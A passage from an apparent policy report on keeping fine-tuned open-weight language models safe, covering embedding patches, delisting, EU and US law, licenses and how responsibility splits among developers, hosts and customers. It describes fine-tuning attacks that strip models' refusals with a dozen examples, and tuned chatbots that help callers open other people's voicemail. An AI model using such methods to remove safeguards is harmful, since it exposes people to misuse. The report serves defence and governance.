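The cost of retraining limits small hosts more than large ones. Microsoft could afford to retrain a 671-billion-parameter model. A company that mainly rents out computing might be able to retrain one or two popular models, but not all the models it offers.

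Customers' expectations may be the strongest deterrent to changing or retiring a model. A business that has tested its product on a particular model wants that model to stay available and unchanged, and a researcher who reports results needs others to be able to repeat them. Microsoft gave its retrained model a separate name so customers could choose between the two versions, but this approach depends on customers choosing the safer one.

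MAI-DS-R1 seems to have kept few users. The version Microsoft published on Hugging Face had 284 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies connected to the site offers it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosts, no host has served the model since December 12, 2025, according to the service's *MAI DS R1* page. Customers may have moved to newer models, as they would have done with R1 too, so the figures don't prove that people rejected MAI-DS-R1 for being safer. They do suggest that publishing a better version of somebody else's model isn't enough to replace the original.

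### Small patches for released weights

Developers could make updates easier to adopt by shipping a patch much smaller than a new model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a short sequence of learned numbers before every user's message.

A language model first turns each token of a message into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The patch, $P$, consists of 50 extra embeddings that don't correspond to any words. For Llama 2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003 percent as many as the model has. At two bytes per number, the patch would take up about 0.4 megabytes and the model more than 13 gigabytes.

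The method works like this:

1. Choose a safer model as a teacher. It can be a different kind of model, and the developer needs only its written answers.
2. Start the patch from the embeddings of a short instruction, such as a request for safe responses.
3. Train the patch, and nothing else, so that the flawed model gives the teacher's answers.
4. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the teacher and an unsafe one from the flawed model.
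5. Train the patch again so that the model prefers the safe answer in each pair.

The third step minimizes

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p\big(y \mid [P;\ E_x];\ \theta\big)$$

where $E_x$ stands for the embeddings of the user's message, $y$ for the teacher's answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights, which stay frozen. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, except that the only numbers free to change are those in $P$. Arif and colleagues found that this step alone kept the writing fluent but improved safety only a little, while the preference training alone improved safety but produced worse text.

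In a test on toxic language, the patch reduced Llama 2's toxicity score by 69 percent and slowed the model's answers by 2.5 percent. A LoRA adapter with about 200 times as many trainable parameters reduced the score by 73 percent but slowed answers by 24 percent. Arif and colleagues also patched three models that readily complied with harmful requests, and found that the patched models resisted attacks about as well as their safer teacher models.

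The second result is encouraging for tuned copies, because those three models had received ordinary instruction tuning and become too compliant, much like the telephone company's chatbot. But the researchers trained each patch for one model. A developer that published a single patch for its base model couldn't assume it would work on thousands of customers' copies, each with different weights. A host would have to test the patch on each copy and train a separate one where it failed.

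Patches for different problems also interfere with each other. One patch against toxic language reduced the share of test prompts that produced toxic text from 100 to 43 percent. When Arif and colleagues averaged it with a patch against gender bias, the share returned to 100 percent. When they froze the first patch and trained a second one to use with it, the share was 83 percent. The best combined result, 58 percent, came from training a single patch on both problems in turn while repeating examples from the first, but this was still worse than the toxicity patch alone. A developer that issues a patch every month would therefore do better to retrain one patch than to have hosts combine a dozen separate ones.

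A host can make such a patch without the developer's help, because the method needs only the published weights and a safer model to imitate. The host would have to check that the safer model's license allows this use of its answers. A closed vendor could also make the patch and apply it on its own servers without asking anyone, but a person who downloads a model and runs it at home can leave the patch out. Still, for a business that never meant to weaken its model, adding a file of less than half a megabyte is much easier than replacing the model and repeating the tuning job.

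### Removing a model from a host's catalog

If no repair works, a host can delist the model, meaning it stops running the model or offering the file. Sites that distribute models have done this mostly to individual versions that users uploaded. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others with similar uses. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

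Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, took a broader step in May 2025 by banning all models made to imitate real people. Users had used these models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models.

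Users spent that time downloading the models from Civitai and uploading them to Hugging Face, in an archiving effort they organized on the chat service Discord, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice can therefore defeat the purpose of delisting an open model. When a vendor retires a closed model, notice helps businesses prepare without giving them a chance to save the model, because they never have access to its files.

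Delisting a model can still reduce misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. If anybody can exploit a weakness with a dozen examples, deterring casual users might prevent a good deal of harm.

To delist a flawed base model thoroughly, a site would also have to find the versions that users have made from it, which often have unrelated names. Tse and colleagues describe ways to infer which base model a version came from and to put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some changes. A determined person can defeat both, but most people who upload a tuned model have no reason to try.

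### One weakness over 180 days

A hypothetical case shows how these responses combine. A researcher publishes a dozen harmless-looking fine-tuning examples that remove the refusals of two models, one closed and one open. The closed model's vendor has 1,000 fine-tuned copies in use. Five hosts each serve 200 fine-tuned copies of the open model, also 1,000 in total, and customers have also downloaded 200 of these copies. Six percent of each model's copies are unsafe, either because somebody used the published examples or because ordinary fine-tuning data happened to have the same effect. That makes 60 unsafe copies at the vendor, 12 at each host and 12 among the downloads.

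On day 1, the closed vendor blocks training files that contain the examples and suspends two accounts that have clearly exploited them. The open model's developer publishes a warning and a tool for detecting the examples. Two of the five hosts install the tool that day, and a third does within the week. The other two do nothing, so attackers turned away elsewhere can take their files to those hosts or train the model on their own hardware.

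By day 30, the vendor has retested all 1,000 copies and repaired or disabled the 60 that failed. Three hosts have done the same for their 600 copies, but the other two still have 24 unsafe copies. The developer has released new weights that resist the trick. The first three hosts offer them for new jobs, but most of their customers keep their existing copies because those passed the new test and still answer billing questions well.

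On day 180, the vendor retires the old base model, as it announced on the first day, and any remaining copies stop working. A fourth host has retested its copies after one of them embarrassed a customer. The fifth still runs the old model and accepts the researcher's examples.

| Unsafe copies still running | Closed vendor | Five hosts | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
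| Day 180 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The comparison assumes that the tests find every unsafe copy and that the closed vendor acts promptly. If the vendor only changed its screening for new jobs, all 60 of its unsafe copies would keep running until the old model retired on day 180, a worse result than the hosts achieved. With five hosts, one company's inaction harms only its own customers, and the telephone company would be safe by day 30 if it had chosen one of the three careful hosts. A closed vendor protects customers faster when it responds well, but all of its customers depend on the same decision.

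The 12 downloaded copies stay the same throughout. The hosts know who downloaded them and can send each customer a warning, a repaired adapter or a small patch. The telephone company would probably install a repair if it learned that its chatbot was helping callers open other people's voicemail. A customer who had removed the refusals on purpose would ignore the message. Anyone who saved the original weights can also read about the trick on day 180 and still use it on a fresh copy.

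## Dividing responsibility between open-weight developers and hosts

In that example, one host keeps fine-tuning a flawed model for 180 days after a public warning. It is usually clear who should have acted when the model is closed, because one company controls every step, but with open weights the developer, the host and the customer can each blame the other two. The European Union has gone furthest in defining when fine-tuning someone else's model makes a company responsible for the result.

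### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

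The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main sign of such a change is the amount of computing:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

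A company that doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold of about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the heavier safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

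The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change for modifiers. The European Commission's answers to common questions still included the one-third rule in spring 2026.

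### How far an ordinary job falls below the line

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$ for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens. Meta reports training Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. The telephone company's three epochs come to about 1.5 million tokens.

| Training on Llama 3.1 8B | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
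| Meta's pretraining | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| The one-third threshold | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| An attack as long as the longest in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ |
| The telephone company's job | 1.5 million | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ |

The threshold is more than 3 million times the compute used by the job. With LoRA the gap would be slightly wider, because the host doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. Even the attack, which is far longer than any ordinary customer's job, would have to be about 16,000 times longer to make the attacker a provider.

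Although computing power is a reasonable measure of how much new ability someone has added to a model, it is a poor measure of how much safety they have removed. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, at a cost of 20 cents. The European Commission's underlying test could still cover such a case, since a model with systemic risk arguably poses a different risk once it has lost its refusals. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, also points out that compute isn't the only criterion. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with using more than a third of the original compute. This rule probably won't affect a host that runs ordinary LoRA jobs.

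Orrick warns that the guidelines don't settle whether a series of small modifications can add up to a new model, and advises companies to keep track of them. This should matter little to a host, because its customers' fine-tuning jobs mostly start from the same base model and produce separate copies. Reaching the threshold would take more than 3 million jobs like the telephone company's, run one after another on a single copy.

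### Who answers for the tuned copy

If the tuning makes neither the host nor the customer a provider, the original developer is the obvious candidate for responsibility. Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines addresses this point and concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even though it didn't make the change. An exception applies if a company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, similarly treats a business that tunes a model modestly as the provider of an AI system only, and leaves the duties for the model itself with whoever already held them.

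On this reading, Meta would be responsible for a chatbot it has never seen, fine-tuned on data it doesn't have. The Act doesn't require the telephone company or Together AI to tell Meta about the fine-tuning.

Meta's duties would also be light. Because Llama 3.1 8B is far below the systemic-risk threshold, Meta would have to meet only documentation and copyright requirements, and would not have to ensure that the model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Meta released the model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply.

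Closed vendors are in a different position because a footnote in the guidelines lets the European Commission consider who controls the weights when deciding who modified a model. The footnote gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. OpenAI holds the weights throughout a customer's fine-tuning job, so it may count as the company that made the change. The Commission also treats later work by the same provider as part of the same model, so a copy tuned at OpenAI could fall under duties that OpenAI already has. Together AI also holds the weights during a job, but it has no provider's duties for Llama to begin with. This gap in responsibility arises only when the developer and the host are different companies.

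The telephone company has a separate duty to make sure callers know they are dealing with an AI, because it offers the chatbot under its own name. The guidelines don't cover other EU laws, and privacy law could well apply to a chatbot that helps people open an ex-partner's messages.

One of the 2026 amendments concerns safeguards. It prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban applies both to apps built for this purpose and to providers of general-purpose generative AI that lack reasonable safeguards. It covers only images, video and audio, but this kind of rule would matter here because it requires the provider to take reasonable steps against a particular misuse, regardless of training compute.

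### State laws in the United States

Three states have passed safety laws for the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

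New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

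None of these laws targets a company that only hosts and tunes other companies' models. SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward the $10^{26}$ operations, but it counts only the computing that a developer itself uses, and the telephone company's fine-tuning job would fall short by a factor of more than a billion. A large cloud company that also trains frontier models could have duties as a developer, but those duties would concern catastrophes, which don't include a chatbot helping callers get into other people's voicemail.

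SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with tuning directly. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor versions derived from it caused critical harm. Anyone who tuned such a model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken over the developer's role. That threshold is about a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill, which is close to the EU's threshold. The main difference is that, below the threshold, SB 1047 would have expressly kept the original developer responsible for other people's tuned copies, while lawyers have to infer this under EU rules.

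### What licenses pass down the chain

Developers can fill some of these gaps by contract. Thinking Machines' use policy for its published models applies to the weights and to "any modified version", so it covers every tuned copy of Inkling. Under the policy, a company that offers the model through its own product is responsible for its users' compliance. If Together AI tuned Inkling for the telephone company, Together would be responsible to Thinking Machines Lab for how the telephone company used it, and the telephone company would be responsible for how its callers used it.

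The policy also forbids using the model to disclose private information without authorization, which covers the ex-partner's messages. It bars attempts to remove the model's built-in safety measures for prohibited purposes. It also requires anyone who offers the model to the public to disclose its known material risks.

Meta's Llama 4 Community License (2025) works in much the same way. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the license, which incorporates Meta's use policy. That policy prohibits intentionally circumventing safety measures and requires users to disclose known dangers. Users must also cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads somebody else to bring a claim against Meta. Anyone who distributes a tuned model must give it a name beginning with "Llama", which could complicate the EU's exception for companies that market a modified model under their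 own name.

Both developers' terms are aimed at people who misuse a model on purpose. The telephone company didn't try to remove any safety measures, so it probably hasn't broken the rule about them. It also has no known risk to disclose, because it hasn't tested the chatbot for one. A customer who tests and finds a problem therefore has more duties than one who never tests. Requiring a safety test after tuning would fix this, but neither developer does.

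Many open models come with even fewer conditions. The MIT license, which Microsoft used for MAI-DS-R1, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, and it disclaims all liability.

Orrick recommends that providers who may be held responsible for modified models require licensees to report their tuning promptly, allow audits, supply documents, limit the kinds of tuning they do and pay any fines their breaches cause. These terms are practical for a commercial license with a few dozen customers but poorly suited to a model that anyone can download, because the developer would have to process reports from thousands of strangers.

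Such terms could also disqualify a developer from legal exemptions. The EU excuses providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk from several documentation duties, but only if everyone may access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts reasonable restrictions, however, on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Orrick notes that nobody has defined which terms qualify. A duty to run a published safety test before deploying a tuned copy seems easier to defend than a duty to let the developer audit the customer's files, but a cautious developer might leave out both.

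### The division of tasks in voluntary guidance

Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns much of the work to whoever uses a model. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) recommends that organizations reassess a model's risks after fine-tuning it. NIST's broader 2023 risk framework recommends monitoring pretrained models as part of regular maintenance. Both recommendations would have helped the telephone company, but neither specifies whether the host or the customer should carry it out.

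The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) divides responsibility for open models among providers that train them, adapters that fine-tune them, hosting services that make them available and application developers that build them into products.

These roles can be hard to assign to companies. Together AI hosts the model and runs the tuning job, while the telephone company chooses the training data and builds the chatbot. Either could be the adapter, and if each assumes the other is, nobody checks the dialogues. A contract for hosted tuning could prevent this by stating each company's responsibilities.

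The nonprofit developed its list of measures at a workshop with GitHub. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) describes the resulting report as guidance for those who build, host, adapt and serve open models. According to a comparison by Casper and colleagues, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) discusses filtering training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages and tracing modified versions. It also discusses use policies, documentation, incident reports and monitoring for misuse.

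Most of the first group is the developer's responsibility, because that work has to happen before release. A host can do everything in the second group for its own service, and is better placed than the developer to monitor misuse because it sees the requests.

### Responsibility in proportion to control

Behind these different rules is a common idea, that responsibility should follow control. Applied to fine-tuning, the argument goes like this:

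1. It is unfair to hold a party responsible for a harm it couldn't have prevented, and doing so prevents nothing.
2. It is also unreasonable to demand a precaution that costs more than the harm it avoids.
3. The developer, the host and the customer control different steps, so each can prevent some harms that the others can't.
4. Therefore each should answer for the harms that it alone could have prevented at reasonable cost.

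The second premise has a standard form in American law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. In terms of the difference a precaution makes, it is reasonable to require one if

$$B < \Delta p \cdot L$$

where $B$ is its cost, $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and $L$ the loss if the harm occurs.

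A host could have a language model read every customer's file before tuning. Reading the telephone company's half a million tokens might cost $1. Suppose the company's chatbot has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 in harm, and that reading the file would halve this risk. Reading it would then prevent $2,500 in expected harm. Even if only one customer in 100 has a file this bad, the average benefit is $25 per job, so the host should have every file read. These figures are invented, but the benefit exceeds the cost by enough to also pay staff to check the flagged dialogues.

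The same formula supports leaving the developer out of that task. To read the dialogues, Meta would need to obtain files from every host, which would be very expensive and raise serious privacy problems.

#### Harms that more than one party could prevent

The word "alone" in the argument's conclusion is a problem. Suppose that 1,000 tuned copies of a model would cause harm if nobody took precautions. A host's checks would prevent 60 percent of these harms, and hardening by the developer would prevent 50 percent. If the two work independently, the harms divide as follows.

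| Who could have prevented the harm | Number of harms |
|---|---|
| Only the host | 300 |
| Only the developer | 200 |
| Either one | 300 |
| Neither | 200 |

If each party is responsible only for harms that it alone could have prevented, neither is responsible for the 300 that either could have prevented. The developer can blame the host for not checking, and the host can blame the developer for not hardening the model. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Casper and colleagues cite her work in arguing that open-weight models make accountability harder to determine because they often pass through several companies and countries.

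The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This avoids paying for two precautions when one is enough. Today the host can usually prevent the loss of refusals most cheaply, because screening and testing work on any model, while hardening a model against fine-tuning is still unreliable. For knowledge of biological weapons, the developer can do so most cheaply, because a host can't filter the pretraining data.

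But Calabresi's approach relies on one precaution working, and no defense against harmful fine-tuning is that dependable. In the example, the host's checks let through 400 of the 1,000 harms, and hardening would stop half of those. It is better to drop "alone" and ask whether each party skipped a precaution that was reasonable given what the others were likely to do. This resembles the Partnership on AI's approach of giving every role its own tasks. If the developer and the host both did nothing, they would then share responsibility for the 300 harms.

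#### Avoiding duties by giving up control

If duties are assigned according to control, a company can avoid them by giving up control. A developer can do this by publishing its weights. A host can do it by letting customers write their own training code, giving them the fine-tuned model immediately, and keeping no record of the code or the model.

EU law already allows a developer to pass responsibility to another company. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, and another company builds the model into a product there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The developer gives up any European sales and has none of a provider's duties. Nissenbaum criticized something similar in 1996, when software companies claimed full ownership of their programs while disclaiming responsibility for what the programs did.

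A company chooses whether to give up control of a model, so it can reasonably be held responsible for that choice. A developer should answer for whether releasing the weights was reasonable given what it knew or could have found out, for instance through a worst-case test. A host should answer for whether it tested a copy before the customer downloaded it. Neither has to answer for everything that happens afterward.

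Some people think even this asks too much of developers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, opposing SB 1047 in an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, argued that developers can't predict every possible use of their models. That is a good objection to holding Meta liable for whatever the telephone company's chatbot does, but a weaker one to requiring Meta to plan for the general problem. Researchers have known since 2023 that ordinary tuning can weaken refusals, so Meta could expect some customers to have this problem without knowing which ones.

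How strict release rules should be depends on what one expects from open models. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argues that policy should support them for their social benefits while funding efforts to monitor risks and create safeguards. It also notes that the Partnership on AI's guidance at the time recommended against open release of the most capable models. EU law takes a middle course by exempting open-source developers from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

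#### Developers who are abroad or gone

A host may earn money for years from a model whose developer has shut down or is in a country where customers could not realistically sue it. The AI Act applies to foreign developers and generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, but providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't need one. A small team could publish a model under the MIT license and disband, and a European host could keep tuning it with nobody left to warn of a weakness or release a fix.

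On a strict reading of the control argument, the host isn't responsible for the developer's failure to harden the model. But the host chose to offer that model. It can compare models before adding one to its catalog, charge more for the extra checks a fragile model needs, or drop the model.

Similarly, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, lets an injured person claim against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The importer brought the product to market and is within a court's reach, even though it didn't design the product. The directive covers software, but it is uncertain how courts will apply it to a service that tunes open-weight models.

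If hosts have to take on the duties of absent developers, they may offer only models from large companies, which would make it harder for small developers to reach users. Requiring hosts to test each model before listing it would do less harm than requiring them to make up for everything its developer neglected.

#### Customers who would rather tune at home

Stricter duties for hosts could also drive customers to fine-tune models on their own hardware, without the host's protection. The European Commission had a related concern when it set a high threshold for regulating developers who modify existing models. It says the threshold lets most developers build on those models without excessive regulatory burden.

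Whether a duty does more harm than good depends on how many customers leave. Suppose that hosts now catch 40 of every 100 jobs that would produce a harmful copy, and that a new duty would raise this to 60. If a fraction $x$ of these customers leave and nobody catches their copies, the number of harmful copies that slip through is

$$40(1 - x) + 100x = 40 + 60x$$

Before the duty, the number was 60, so the duty helps as long as fewer than a third of these customers leave. A business like the telephone company probably wouldn't leave. It came to a host to avoid running its own machines, and a check that takes an hour and adds a few dollars to the price wouldn't remove that reason. A customer who wants a model without refusals would leave at the first serious obstacle, but could have tuned one at home anyway.

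A duty could still fail this test if it caused long delays or rejected many harmless files. For example, a host that rejected hospitals' data because it mentions drugs would push careful customers to fine-tune without any checks. This is a reason to prefer duties that place little burden on honest customers, such as screening and testing, over ones that slow every job, such as having a person review each file.

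### Sharing responsibility for the 1,000 dialogues

Suppose the telephone company fine-tunes Llama through Together AI, and the chatbot then helps a caller read an ex-partner's messages. Meta, Together AI, and the telephone company could each have done something to prevent this.

| Party | What it could have done | Whether somebody else could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Harden the model, measure how far ordinary business data weakens its refusals, and publish the result | A host could do both, but would have to repeat the work that every other host was doing |
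| Host | Read all 1,000 dialogues, compare the model's refusals before and after the job, and repair or withhold the copy | The customer could test the copy, but might not know that tuning can weaken refusals |
| Customer | Ask who handled the calls, remove the 20 bad dialogues, and test the chatbot on requests it should refuse | A host could find suspicious dialogues, but couldn't always tell whether a caller had permission |

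The telephone company bears most of the responsibility for the contents of the file. It employed the person who helped those callers, it knows its own rules on opening other people's accounts, and it uploaded 1,000 transcripts that nobody had read. Some of the bad dialogues may look ordinary to an outsider. When an employee resets a voicemail PIN, only the company's records show whether the employee was helping a customer or a stalker.

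Together AI should be responsible for the missing test. It runs many fine-tuning jobs and can be expected to know that fine-tuning weakens refusals, while the telephone company can't be expected to know this. Together AI also sells the service and can spread the cost of a test over all its customers.

Meta bears less responsibility than the host because hardening Llama against harmful fine-tuning might not have worked, and Meta couldn't have seen the fine-tuning file. Its share would be larger if it had measured how easily fine-tuning weakens Llama's refusals and withheld a bad result.

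Suppose the telephone company had removed all 20 bad dialogues, and the 980 ordinary ones still weakened the model's refusals, as the harmless Alpaca data did in the 2023 experiments. Because cleaning the data would not have prevented the harm, most of the responsibility would shift to the host, whose test would have caught the problem, and some to the developer, which could have warned that harmless data has this effect.

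Current rules divide responsibility differently. On Orrick's reading of EU law, Meta keeps the duties for the model, though it had the least control over this job. Together AI could have caught the problem most cheaply, but it has no duties as a model provider and, judging by its published guides, doesn't promise customers that it will run a safety test. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply. Unlike EU law, Meta's license shifts responsibility to the model's users by making them cover claims against Meta.

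### What developers could give to hosts

A host can do more if the developer helps, and most of that help would take the developer little effort. The AI Act requires providers to give businesses that build on a model information about its intended tasks, technical design and training data. The European Commission's list of what this covers does not include how well the model's refusals survive fine-tuning, and providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty, so for now such help would mostly be voluntary.

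A developer could publish some of the safety data it used to train the model to refuse harmful requests, so that hosts could mix it into customers' fine-tuning jobs. The difficult cases would be the most useful, because a host's own substitute data is least likely to cover them well. A developer worried about attackers studying the examples could share them only with hosts that agree to keep them private. The license would also have to allow commercial use, which the BeaverTails license does not.

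A host could test tuned copies with the developer's questions and scoring method, then compare the results with the original model's scores. Because safety scores vary from run to run, the developer should report the spread over several runs as well as the average. The developer could also publish the results of tuning the model on ordinary business data, including the number of steps and the learning rate at which refusals began to fail. Hosts could use these figures to set their default limits.

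Safe LoRA and LoX work best with both the finished model and the version from before safety training. Publishing the earlier version gives attackers a model that never learned to refuse, but this adds little risk when anyone can remove the finished model's refusals for a few dollars. A developer that does manage to harden its finished model against such tampering should withhold the earlier version or share it only with hosts, because attackers could otherwise start from that version instead.

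**Notice of weaknesses.** Software companies commonly warn businesses that depend on their code before publishing a security flaw, so the businesses have time to install a fix. A model developer could do the same when it learns of a set of fine-tuning examples that breaks its model's refusals, sending hosts the examples, a detector for them and a patch a week or two before the public announcement. But the developer may not know who the hosts are, because a permissive license doesn't require them to register. It would need a mailing list that hosts choose to join, and some way to check that attackers aren't joining too.

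Hosts would also have to send information back to the developer, because they see failures in customers' jobs that the developer never sees. A host could report, without identifying the customer, that a certain kind of harmless file keeps weakening a model's refusals.

Early warnings would also make it easier to judge a host that does nothing. Without a warning, the host still tuning the flawed model on day 180 could plausibly claim it had never heard of the problem.
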